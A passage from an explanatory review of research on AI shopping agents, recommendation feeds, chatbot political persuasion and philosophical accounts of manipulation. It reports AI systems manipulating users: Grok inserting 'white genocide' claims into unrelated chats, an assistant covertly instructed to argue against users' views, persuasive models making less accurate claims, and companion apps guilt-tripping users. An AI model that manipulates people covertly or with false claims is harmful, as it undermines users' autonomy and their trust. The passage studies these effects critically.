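| Facebook: spread across categories | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook: variety of followers' personalities | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books and podcasts: spread across categories | +0.29 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Films, books and podcasts: variety of content | +0.29 | −0.18 |

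In both studies, the generic agent favoured popular items more than the personalised agent did and chose a wider range. In the second study, the personalised agent's picks were more distinctive than the person's own, while the generic agent's were much less distinctive but covered a wider range. For example, a generic agent might choose the best-known film in each genre, while a personalised one might choose several little-known films about space.

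Popularity is an imperfect measure of how alike people are. If an agent picked the same obscure podcast for all 348 people, each would score as distinctive, even though they would all be listening to the same thing. The researchers checked whether people with unusual tastes got unusual picks, and mostly they did not. The agents did better on this test when they saw which films, books or podcasts the person had chosen, but their picks became less distinctive and narrower. Picking items one at a time instead of all at once had the same drawback.

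The second study also tested a gentler influence, the order in which people saw items when making their own choices. The order was random, set by a generic AI, or personalised for them, and it made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. Every item was only a little scrolling away, and people apparently kept looking until they found what they wanted, which they don't do when they delegate the choice.

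Neither study shows that anyone's tastes changed, because nobody had to watch the films or read the books. The studies also didn't measure how much people would enjoy the picks, so they can't show whether the agents chose better or worse than people do. In the Facebook study, the user already liked both pages in each pair, so even a user who was happy with every pick could have ended up with a more ordinary collection.

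Results may also vary with the agent's task. Conlon and Schwardmann cite one study in which AI agents acting for people reduced the differences between those people, and another in which such agents amplified the differences.

### What shopping agents buy

Companies already offer shopping agents. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) lists several, including Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can fill a basket and make routine purchases, and Meta's Muse, which can buy things once the customer approves.

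In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight real Amazon listings for each of eight kinds of product. They told AI agents to choose something that would suit a typical person and shuffled the listings between trials. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 bought one particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while agents running on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. An even split among the eight watches would have given it 12.5%. The agents never bought some brands of stapler.

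The agents did not always choose the best product. With everything else equal, all three models preferred items in the top row of the page. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, and Claude favoured the two middle columns. When one item differed from the rest only in having a slightly higher customer rating, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 15% of the time. Sellers can exploit such quirks. In a quarter of the trials, having an AI rewrite a product's description significantly increased that product's share of sales.

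An agent's favourites can also change suddenly. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's purchases shifted substantially between products, and it went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row. If thousands of customers had been using it, their purchases would have shifted together overnight, even though their own tastes had not changed.

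These models are now old, and the study did not compare them with human shoppers. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews the early evidence and concludes that demand from AI agents may be more uniform than demand from people, but that researchers have barely explored what this means for consumer markets.

Competition between models would preserve some variety if each had its own favourites, as with the fitness watches, but different models can also share a favourite. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents hire freight companies. Agents built on three different models all favoured the same company on the first day. Business became much more concentrated when agents could choose from about ten of the 20 companies instead of a shorter list, perhaps because the shared favourite was then more often among the options. The study used only one wording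 for the instructions, so the favourite might change with a different prompt.

Customers can avoid much of this by saying what they want. When Allouah and colleagues specified a budget, colour or brand, the newest models they tested almost always followed it. Customers who ask only for "a good watch" leave the choice to the model's defaults.

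## Do personalised feeds and AI persuasion unite people, divide them or leave them unmoved?

Simulations can show how a feed might make people more alike, and short tasks can show what people do within minutes of using a chatbot. In field experiments, which come closer to everyday life, researchers change a real product, or a close copy of one, for some randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest.

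Some people expect such experiments to find convergence on popular items, because systems that learn from past behaviour tend to recommend hits. Others expect people to separate into groups, because each person gets more of what they already like. Sceptics expect little lasting effect, because people will return to their settled tastes and opinions.

| Prediction | Choices of music, films or products | Political views |
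|---|---|---|
| Convergence on popular items | Hits take a larger share, and people's choices differ less | Left and right move closer together |
| Separation into groups | Each person's choices narrow, and people differ more | Left and right move apart, or like each other less |
| Little lasting effect | Any change fades when the system stops | Views stay the same as those of people whose feed did not change |

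A feed could also push everyone in the same direction, like the biased writing assistants described earlier. This would change the average opinion but not necessarily bring people's opinions closer together.

### Podcasts on Spotify

In April 2019 Spotify added a row of ten suggestions, "Podcasts to Try", near the top of its app's home page. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed two weeks of data on 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. For a randomly chosen group, software picked the podcasts using each person's music history. Everyone else saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

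The personalised row increased streaming by 29%, from about 8 podcasts per 100 users to about 10. Among people who streamed anything, individual listening was 11.5% less diverse, measured by entropy across 13 categories. Differences between listeners were 6% higher. The most popular podcasts also took a smaller share of streaming, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.69 to 0.64. The last three results fit separation better than convergence.

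The personalised row also attracted new listeners, so the two groups compared for breadth contained somewhat different people. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast anyway, and found that their breadth fell too. But most people listened to very little, and someone who tries only one true-crime podcast in a fortnight will look narrow whatever their tastes are.

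The evidence that tastes themselves changed is weak. When people found podcasts elsewhere in the app, such as by searching, the breadth of their listening was 3% lower, but they did not differ significantly more from one another. The effects shrank quickly after the two weeks, and some disappeared. Spotify briefly removed the row and later gave everyone the personalised version, which would have helped to erase the difference between the groups.

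Lee and Hosanagar found nearly the opposite in a 2019 field experiment, which Holtz and colleagues summarise. Introducing a recommender left the range of what each person consumed unchanged or slightly wider, but made consumption as a whole less varied. Holtz and colleagues point out that the two studies used different algorithms, settings and measures. The measures can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the Spotify experiment found more variety even when the researchers counted individual podcasts instead of categories.

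Another likely reason is that the recommenders replaced different things. Spotify's control group saw a list of hits, and almost any personalisation would spread listeners out compared with that. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, described earlier, a list of best-sellers concentrated sales more than any recommender did. But when a shop adds its first recommender, it replaces customers' own searching, which may already have been quite varied. So the same software could make people more or less alike, depending on what it replaces.

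Some evidence suggests that ranking on social media concentrates attention. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of the same people at the same time. The algorithmic feed gave more space to a few accounts, and much of the difference came from the account of the platform's owner, Elon Musk. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a switch to a chronological feed and found that users would spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed, whereas ranking concentrated it on accounts that similar users favoured. These findings concern what people see and respond to, and their opinions might not become more alike as a result.

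### Changing people's political feeds

The standard evidence that feeds have little political effect came from the experiment mentioned earlier, published in 2023. Researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election. This changed the political content they saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

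Later experiments changed feeds in other ways. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans. In three of them, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four suggestions. For some people, two suggestions agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed. For others, three agreed and one disagreed.

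The one-sided suggestions changed what people watched. Liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. Choosing at random would have produced a change of about 12 points, so people's choices seem mostly to have reflected what they were offered. Their opinions hardly changed. Most comparisons showed no significant effect, and the largest shift was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments could have detected fairly small effects, and the choice of first video did change the opinions of moderates. In the fourth experiment, assigning people a series of increasingly extreme videos also had little effect.

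The average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of watching YouTube. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or effects on a small number of susceptible people.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how often people on X saw posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. A browser extension used a language model to find these posts. For a week in the summer of 2024, it moved them down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. The study lasted ten days in all, and 1,256 people completed it.

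People who saw fewer hostile posts on X felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds had not changed, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Both results only just reached statistical significance, and the study didn't test how long they lasted. 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

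### Why switching on differs from switching off

The Meta experiment took an algorithm away from people who had already used it, perhaps for years. If the algorithm had changed them early on, removing it might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by also switching an algorithm on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

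Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These people were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the views of people who had been using it.

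The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from traditional news outlets. Some people began to follow conservative activists it had shown them, and those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed. A brief influence on what people click can therefore last if it changes whom they follow.

The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the majority who had not. They might follow the news more closely or be easier to persuade, in which case these differences, rather than the order of events, would explain some of the asymmetry. Random assignment makes comparisons reliable within each group but not between the groups.

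The table sets these experiments side by side.

| Experiment | What changed | For how long | Views on issues | Feelings toward the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Feed became chronological | Three months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Copy of YouTube, 2021–2024 | Suggestions became more one-sided | About 23 minutes | Little or no change | Little or no change |
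| X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | One week | Not measured | About 2 degrees warmer or colder |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | Seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No significant change |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | Seven weeks | No significant change | No significant change |

A week of reranking changed how people felt about the other party, while seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not, perhaps because the reranking was much more targeted. It removed 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen, whereas switching between feeds changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter found that tweets chosen by the engagement ranking made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. But those readers answered while looking at the tweets, and a momentary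 reaction may fade before a survey weeks later.

The findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary of the 2023 experiment that opinions about current issues change faster than political identities. For example, someone may come to care more about immigration within two months but remain a Democrat for decades.

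These experiments provide little evidence that feeds quickly drive left and right apart, and none showed the two sides converging. The clearest effect of a platform's own algorithm was a shift in one direction.

### How much does personalisation add to an argument?

A feed mostly selects what other people have written, while a chatbot can argue with each user directly. The worry is that a chatbot with detailed knowledge of a user will find the argument that persuades them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A model tried to persuade each person of a position, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

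The researchers personalised the arguments in three ways. They told the model what the person thought and why, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, or used software that picked the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 8.3 points, roughly twenty times the average gain from personalisation.

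Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points. Across the instructions, models were more persuasive when they made more claims that someone could check. The methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In these experiments, a good general argument persuaded people almost as well as a tailored one. This weakens the case for one route to convergence described earlier, in which a system uses personal data to push everyone toward the same view more efficiently. The result may not extend to an assistant that can draw on years of private conversations, because the models here had only a person's stated opinion, their reasons and a few facts such as age and party.

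### Arguing against experts

AI can be more persuasive than skilled people, even without much personal information about its audience. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people discussed political issues or a charity by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

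The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters because it wrote faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were bad at telling them apart.

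The AI could also change what people did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on a new decision about donating had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

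### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In all of those conversations, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Ordinary users ask for recipes, spreadsheet help and holiday advice. A company that wanted to change their politics would have to wait for politics to come up or have its chatbot bring it up unprompted. xAI's chatbot Grok did this in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

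Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested gradual, covert persuasion. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used an ordinary assistant. The second used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

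| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

The covert assistant had few opportunities to persuade people about basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic because it is relevant to jobs, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page to encourage suitable conversations, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject.

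Lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain why covert arguments were less persuasive. The estimated effect on people who did receive one was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The arguments were also brief. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

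The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because people gave their opinion immediately after it. If its effect faded as fast as in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where 36 to 42% remained after a month, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly four times the covert effect instead of ten. Covert arguments also had a larger effect when exposure was recent, at 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening in the day before the survey.

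Users with the covert assistant were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made its assistant argue more often or more forcefully would be easier to catch and might lose more customers.

A determined company might be more persuasive than the researchers were, for example by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. It would also have more than eight weeks, although the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. But few people have firm opinions about basic income, so the effect would probably be smaller on views about abortion or a well-known candidate.

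### People like assistants that agree with them

Users may also avoid persuasion by choosing an assistant that shares their views. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 British adults spent three to five minutes discussing one of five topics, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers assigned it at random to argue for or against, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

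People rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm, persuasive and satisfying. Matching their personality did not have this effect, and introverts preferred the extroverted assistant. But assistants that disagreed with people changed their opinions more. Some of this difference would appear without any persuasion, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, which looks like movement toward an assistant that disagreed with them and away from one that agreed.

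If people chose their assistants on this basis, conservatives would use one and liberals another, as many already do with newspapers. The groups would stay apart mainly because they would no longer hear the arguments that might have changed their minds. This would also undo the convergence found by Conlon and Schwardmann, described in the previous section, which seemed to come from a chatbot raising points against the user's first inclination.

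We don't know how strong this pull is, because Eder and colleagues assigned the assistants instead of letting participants choose. Someone may enjoy agreement in a five-minute debate about space exploration but still pick an assistant for its skill with spreadsheets. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found extra flattery unhelpful.

### What it would take to unite a population

Feeds or chatbots could make a whole population think alike only if they pushed in one direction, reached most people, had lasting effects and faced little competition from other influences. Researchers have observed some of these conditions, but not all of them together.

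The best evidence that personalisation tilts feeds in a common direction comes from X, formerly Twitter. Twitter's own researchers reported in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) that its algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left in six of seven countries. They compared it with a chronological feed that the company had given to nearly two million randomly chosen accounts. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Grabowicz, 2025) found that X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Green politicians wrote 23% of politicians' posts but only 5% of those shown in the feed. This skew need not be deliberate, because AfD posts may attract more likes and reposts.

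Other products may lean the other way. Gârbacea cites a 2023 study in which the opinions language models expressed were closer to those of liberal, educated Western people than to those of other groups. Someone who reads X and also asks a chatbot about the news might be pushed in both directions.

Pushing everyone in the same direction may not make their views more alike. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the effect on views of the Trump investigations seemed to be concentrated among his more loyal supporters. If people who already lean right move further right and everyone else stays put, the population becomes more conservative on average and more divided. Some people may also react against the push. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* finds that X amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values, especially Democrats' values. One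 possible reason is that the algorithm rewards replies, as described earlier, and Democrats may often reply to object. This explanation still needs a direct test.

Direct persuasion seems better able to narrow a gap in opinion, because people who disagree with a persuader have further to move. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed the position they were assigned supported it after talking to the AI. A persuasive chatbot that took the same side with everybody could therefore bring opponents and supporters closer, at least for a while.

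Persuasion by chatbot has limited reach because few people use chatbots to talk about politics. Feeds already have wide reach, since most users stay on the default setting. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with its assistant Claude in late September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics or social issues of any kind.

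Suppose 5% of adults had a persuasive conversation like those in the 2026 experiments. Average opinion across the population would move by roughly 0.6 points out of 100 (0.05 × 12.9), and the shift after several months would be about 0.1 points (0.05 × 1.9). A shift of half a point could decide a very close election, but people would still disagree about as much as before.

The evidence on how long these effects last is mixed. Single conversations lose most of their effect within months, and the changes in podcast listening faded even faster. But the accounts that X users had started to follow stayed in their feeds, and a feed, unlike a single conversation, can renew its influence every day. The longest of these feed experiments lasted about three months, which is too short to show the effects of years of exposure.

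Competition between persuaders is the hardest condition to study. In the survey experiments, people heard one persuader with no opponent. In a real campaign, each side would have its own AI, and the effects might largely cancel. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could still tilt such a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If one company supplied both campaigns, competition would offer little protection against that company's preferences.

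## What is wrong with bypassing reasoning or making preferences uniform?

A company does not necessarily wrong people by changing what they want or do, since teachers, friends and novelists do this too. Philosophers who study such influence usually ask whether it is manipulation, which they distinguish from rational persuasion (giving someone reasons to weigh) and from coercion (leaving someone no acceptable alternative). They disagree about how to define manipulation, and three cases help show why.

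- **Infinite scroll:** a video feed has no end, and each clip starts as the last one finishes.
- **Guilt at goodbye:** someone says goodnight to an AI companion, and it replies that it will be miserable without them, as some real companion apps do.
- **The usual restaurant:** someone asks an assistant to arrange dinner on Friday, and it books the place where they always eat.

### Hidden influence, bypassed reason and induced mistakes

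Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, typically by exploiting a weakness. They imagine a martini lover who ought not to drink. Some friends parade perfect martinis in front of the drinker, which is tempting but not manipulative, because the drinker can see what they are doing and take it into account. Other friends secretly plan to prevent an evening of drinking by posting articles about alcohol and weight gain where the drinker will see them. This is manipulation, even though the drinker agrees that the resulting choice is better. Susser and colleagues argue that it is wrong because someone else has covertly taken over part of the decision.

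By this definition, infinite scroll is mostly not manipulative. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar feature, Uber's practice of lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. Drivers may feel pressured, but they probably understand what is happening, so the practice is not obviously manipulative. It would be more worrying if Uber secretly timed its "keep driving" prompts for days when a driver's bills were due. A feed could also hide its influence, without changing how the screen looks, by learning when a viewer usually leaves and saving its best clip for that moment.

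The definition fits guilt less well. People commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, yet these tactics are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip either can't resist it, in which case it is coercion, or can resist it and gives in for a bad reason. This seems too simple. A user who stays ten more minutes to comfort a chatbot has been neither forced nor honestly reasoned with. A better defence is that such appeals are partly hidden, since the user sees the plea but may not know that the company keeps it in the product because it delays people's exit.

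Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers very little, such as subliminal advertising if it worked as well as people imagine. It leaves out the guilt appeal, because the user has to understand the plea and decide how to respond. If it means any influence that isn't a good reason, it covers far too much, including dressing up for a job interview. The restaurant booking is also a problem for the definition, because it bypasses deliberation more completely than the other two cases, since the diner never compares restaurants, but hardly anyone would object to it.

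Robert Noggle offered a third definition in 1996, on which a manipulator tries to give someone false beliefs, draw their attention away from what matters for the choice, or make them feel emotions that don't fit the situation. The guilt appeal is a clear example, because the user has done nothing wrong by going to bed (unless the companion really can suffer). Infinite scroll is harder to classify, since a viewer can have accurate beliefs about the next clip and still watch it. In 2025 Noggle broadened the definition to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgement. This covers a viewer who thinks "I should stop" but keeps watching. It fits less well when a viewer swipes out of habit, because they may make no judgement at the time to act against.

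| | Hidden influence | Bypassing deliberation | Inducing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Usually not, since viewers can see how it works | Often, when habit drives the next swipe | Yes, when viewers stay against their own judgement |
| Guilt at goodbye | Only if the user misunderstands why the plea appears | No, since the user has to respond to the plea | Yes, because the guilt is misplaced |
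| The usual restaurant | Only if the assistant has a concealed motive, such as a commission | Yes | No, if the person still likes the restaurant |

Noggle's broader definition comes closest to what most people would probably say about the three cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that it is not yet clear whether pressure works by making people act against their better judgement.

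### Manipulation through good reasons

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulation need not involve a mistake or a gap in reasoning. If so, a chatbot that gave only sound arguments could still manipulate someone. In one of Gorin's examples, someone plans to tell an enormous lie in two months' time. To win the victim's trust, the liar spends those months giving sensible advice, making true claims and criticising other people's lies, but then has to leave the country before telling the lie. The victim was right to act on what they heard, but if they later found the liar's diary, they could reasonably conclude that the liar had been manipulating them all along.

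In another example, a candidate for president cares only about global warming. She asks pollsters which policies are popular, argues well for those, wins, and then pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. We can suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons to choose her. Gorin thinks manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, so they will use good reasons whenever those work best.

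In the persuasion experiments described in the previous section, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Training a model only to change minds would therefore not favour true claims. A user could check every statement in a conversation, find them all correct, and still not know whether the system would have made false claims if they had been more persuasive.

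Defenders of the hidden-influence account can accept Gorin's examples, because both the liar and the candidate conceal what they are doing. The examples are more damaging to the other two accounts. A defender of either could reply that the liar only prepared to manipulate someone and never did so, but that reply seems hard to justify to the person who has just read the diary.

### Can software manipulate without meaning to?

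Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional. So does Noggle's account, which Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards as the most significant of those that centre on the influencer. This requirement raises the same problem as Fogg's definition of persuasive computers, since a feed can influence people in ways nobody intended. An algorithm that tries thousands of versions of a notification and keeps those that bring people back might settle on messages we would call manipulative if a person had written them.

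The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible responses. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and deny that algorithms manipulate anyone, or say that they do something similar enough to worry about. Michael Klenk's proposal seems the most useful here. He defines manipulation as influence by someone who disregards whether the method reveals reasons for the other person to act. The feed-scoring rule described earlier had no term for whether users would be glad the next day. A company that used such a rule and never checked could be manipulating people through carelessness.

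This definition also fits the restaurant case. The booking reflects a real reason if the assistant chose the place because the person likes it, but not if it chose the place because bookings there are the easiest to complete. However, the definition may cover too much. A baker who lets the smell of bread drift into the street is also indifferent to whether passers-by have a reason to eat a bun. Under this definition, two identical feeds could also differ in whether they are manipulative, depending on how much care their makers took, which users can't see.

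### Defaults and habits

Even when influence over people's choices is unavoidable, some ways of using it are wrong. Every feed has to put something first, and every assistant has to suggest some restaurant before the others. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options, often point out that such influence can't be avoided. For example, a surgeon who describes an operation must mention either the 90% who survive or the 10% who die, and patients are more likely to agree if they hear about the survivors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of influence to bumping into people on a packed underground train. Passengers can't help doing it, but a man on his way to a job interview still has no right to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes.

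The philosopher Neil Levy makes a stronger defence, arguing that many nudges give people reasons. A default can work as a recommendation. Someone who keeps the standard pension plan at work may be sensibly reasoning that whoever chose it knew more about pensions. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) cite Levy in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* when they suggest that recommendations could even increase people's autonomy by making them more responsive to evidence.

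Levy's argument works only if the person who set the default was trying to help. Viewers are right to take the next clip in a feed as a recommendation if it is shown because similar viewers enjoyed it, but not if it is shown because similar viewers couldn't stop watching.

The usefulness of habits, mentioned earlier, is a more general challenge to the worry about bypassed deliberation. Like a habit, a good assistant can serve reasons that a person settled on long ago.

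A reasonable reply is that a habit, or an assistant that acts on one, should stop when those reasons no longer apply. The devaluation experiments described earlier suggest testing whether the assistant still books the same table after the diner has complained twice about the food. An assistant that asks first or books elsewhere is acting on the diner's reasons, even though the diner rarely thinks about them. Much of the unwanted use in the screen-time experiment fails this test, because people carried on after they had decided to cut down.

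People can also authorise influence on themselves in advance. Participants in the scrolling experiment might not have noticed when their videos began slowly dimming, but they had installed the app themselves.

### What does the person lose?

Harm can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong, though it is the most obvious explanation. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Most of us would forgive the friend but still think honest help would have been better. Many philosophers explain this by saying that manipulation undermines autonomy, the ability to run one's own life.

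Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices and that a person who values autonomy need not reject all manipulation, since courtship usually involves some. Her critics reply that people who act on false information or under pressure are less able to achieve their chosen goals, so they lose some control even though they are still choosing. This reply works for the guilt appeal, which interferes with a plan to go to bed, but less well for a system that changes the plan.

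To deal with that case, we need a test for whether someone's wants are their own. Harry Frankfurt proposed that people act freely when they are moved by desires they want to have. The viewer who wants the next clip but wishes they didn't fails this test, while the diner who always eats at the same place and is happy to be that way passes.

The problem with Frankfurt's test is that it compares what people do with what they would choose on reflection, and a system can influence both. Suppose someone watches videos for 150 minutes a night but would choose 30 on reflection. The test gives the same result whether the person cuts down to 30 minutes or comes to believe that 150 is fine. A chatbot might bring about the second outcome by answering every doubt with "you've earned some rest".

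Gorin retells a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele in which a dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder. He hires psychologists who secretly brainwash her, implanting the values of a tireless scholar and removing those that held her back. Beth now works all the time and endorses doing so. The more thorough the brainwashing, the more easily she passes a test based on endorsement.

The same weakness affects the definition of addictive design, which also depends on what people would choose on reflection. A product that changed those choices would stop counting as addictive even though people used it just as much. Studies that compare people's behaviour with their plans, such as the experiment with screen-time limits, would then report that the problem had shrunk.

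John Christman's answer was to look also at how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is someone's own if they would not have resisted its development had they been paying attention to it. Beth presumably would have resisted. A viewer might also have resisted on learning that a feed was showing them item B, from the earlier example, because it makes people easier to retain as users. Someone who grew to love jazz because a friend kept playing it probably would not have resisted.

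Everyone's values, however, come partly from influences they didn't choose, such as their parents and first school. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that critics want history-based tests to distinguish corrupting influences from ordinary ones without drawing an arbitrary line. It is also unclear whether Beth's old or new self should judge the change. Her new self might be grateful for the brainwashing. Her old self would object, but people often grow into values that would have appalled their younger selves. Christman therefore added that the process must not have damaged the person's ability to reflect on it, which is a better standard than the verdict of either self alone.

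A company could tell people how it has been influencing them and see whether they still want the result. This test wouldn't resolve a case like Beth's, but it would catch many ordinary ones. It would also be harder to pass than a satisfaction survey, which measures only whether people endorse the result.

### Sour grapes and exploitation

People also adjust their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour. He argues that people's contentment with a situation doesn't justify it if they are content only because they have stopped wanting anything else.

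Suppose an assistant suggests only restaurants with online booking. After two years its users may have lost interest in the others. Surveys would show that they are highly satisfied, but these would tell us little about whether the narrower choice was good for them. The users might instead have learned something, for example that they prefer places where they can be sure of a table. One way to find out is to bring back the missing options. People who have learned to prefer something will tend to stay with it, while people who had merely resigned themselves may quickly start wanting the alternatives again. (Someone who has forgotten what the alternatives were like may need to try them first.)

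Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez raise a different objection that doesn't depend on hidden influence. In a 2021 paper on the attention economy, they argue that companies that addict people to social media harm them in a demeaning and exploitative way. Two findings from earlier sections support their argument. Some students stay on a platform mainly because everyone else does, so they can't easily refuse its terms, and users' own clicks train the system that keeps them there.

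The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar are more doubtful that individual users are exploited, at least where data is concerned. They define exploitation as taking advantage of a large imbalance in knowledge, power or resources to get someone to accept terms they would otherwise refuse. One person's data is worth almost nothing, and the person gets a free service in return, so Benn and Lazar don't think individual users have much of a complaint. They think users as a group have a stronger complaint, because their combined data is extremely valuable and they have never had the chance to bargain over it together.

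This argument is less reassuring when the complaint is about lost time. In the screen-time experiment, the minority who lost the most time to unwanted use have a substantial individual complaint, even if their data is worth little.

### Why variety might matter

None of the objections so far applies to a million people who get honest advice, think it over and all choose the same film. If something is wrong in this case, it must be the uniformity itself.

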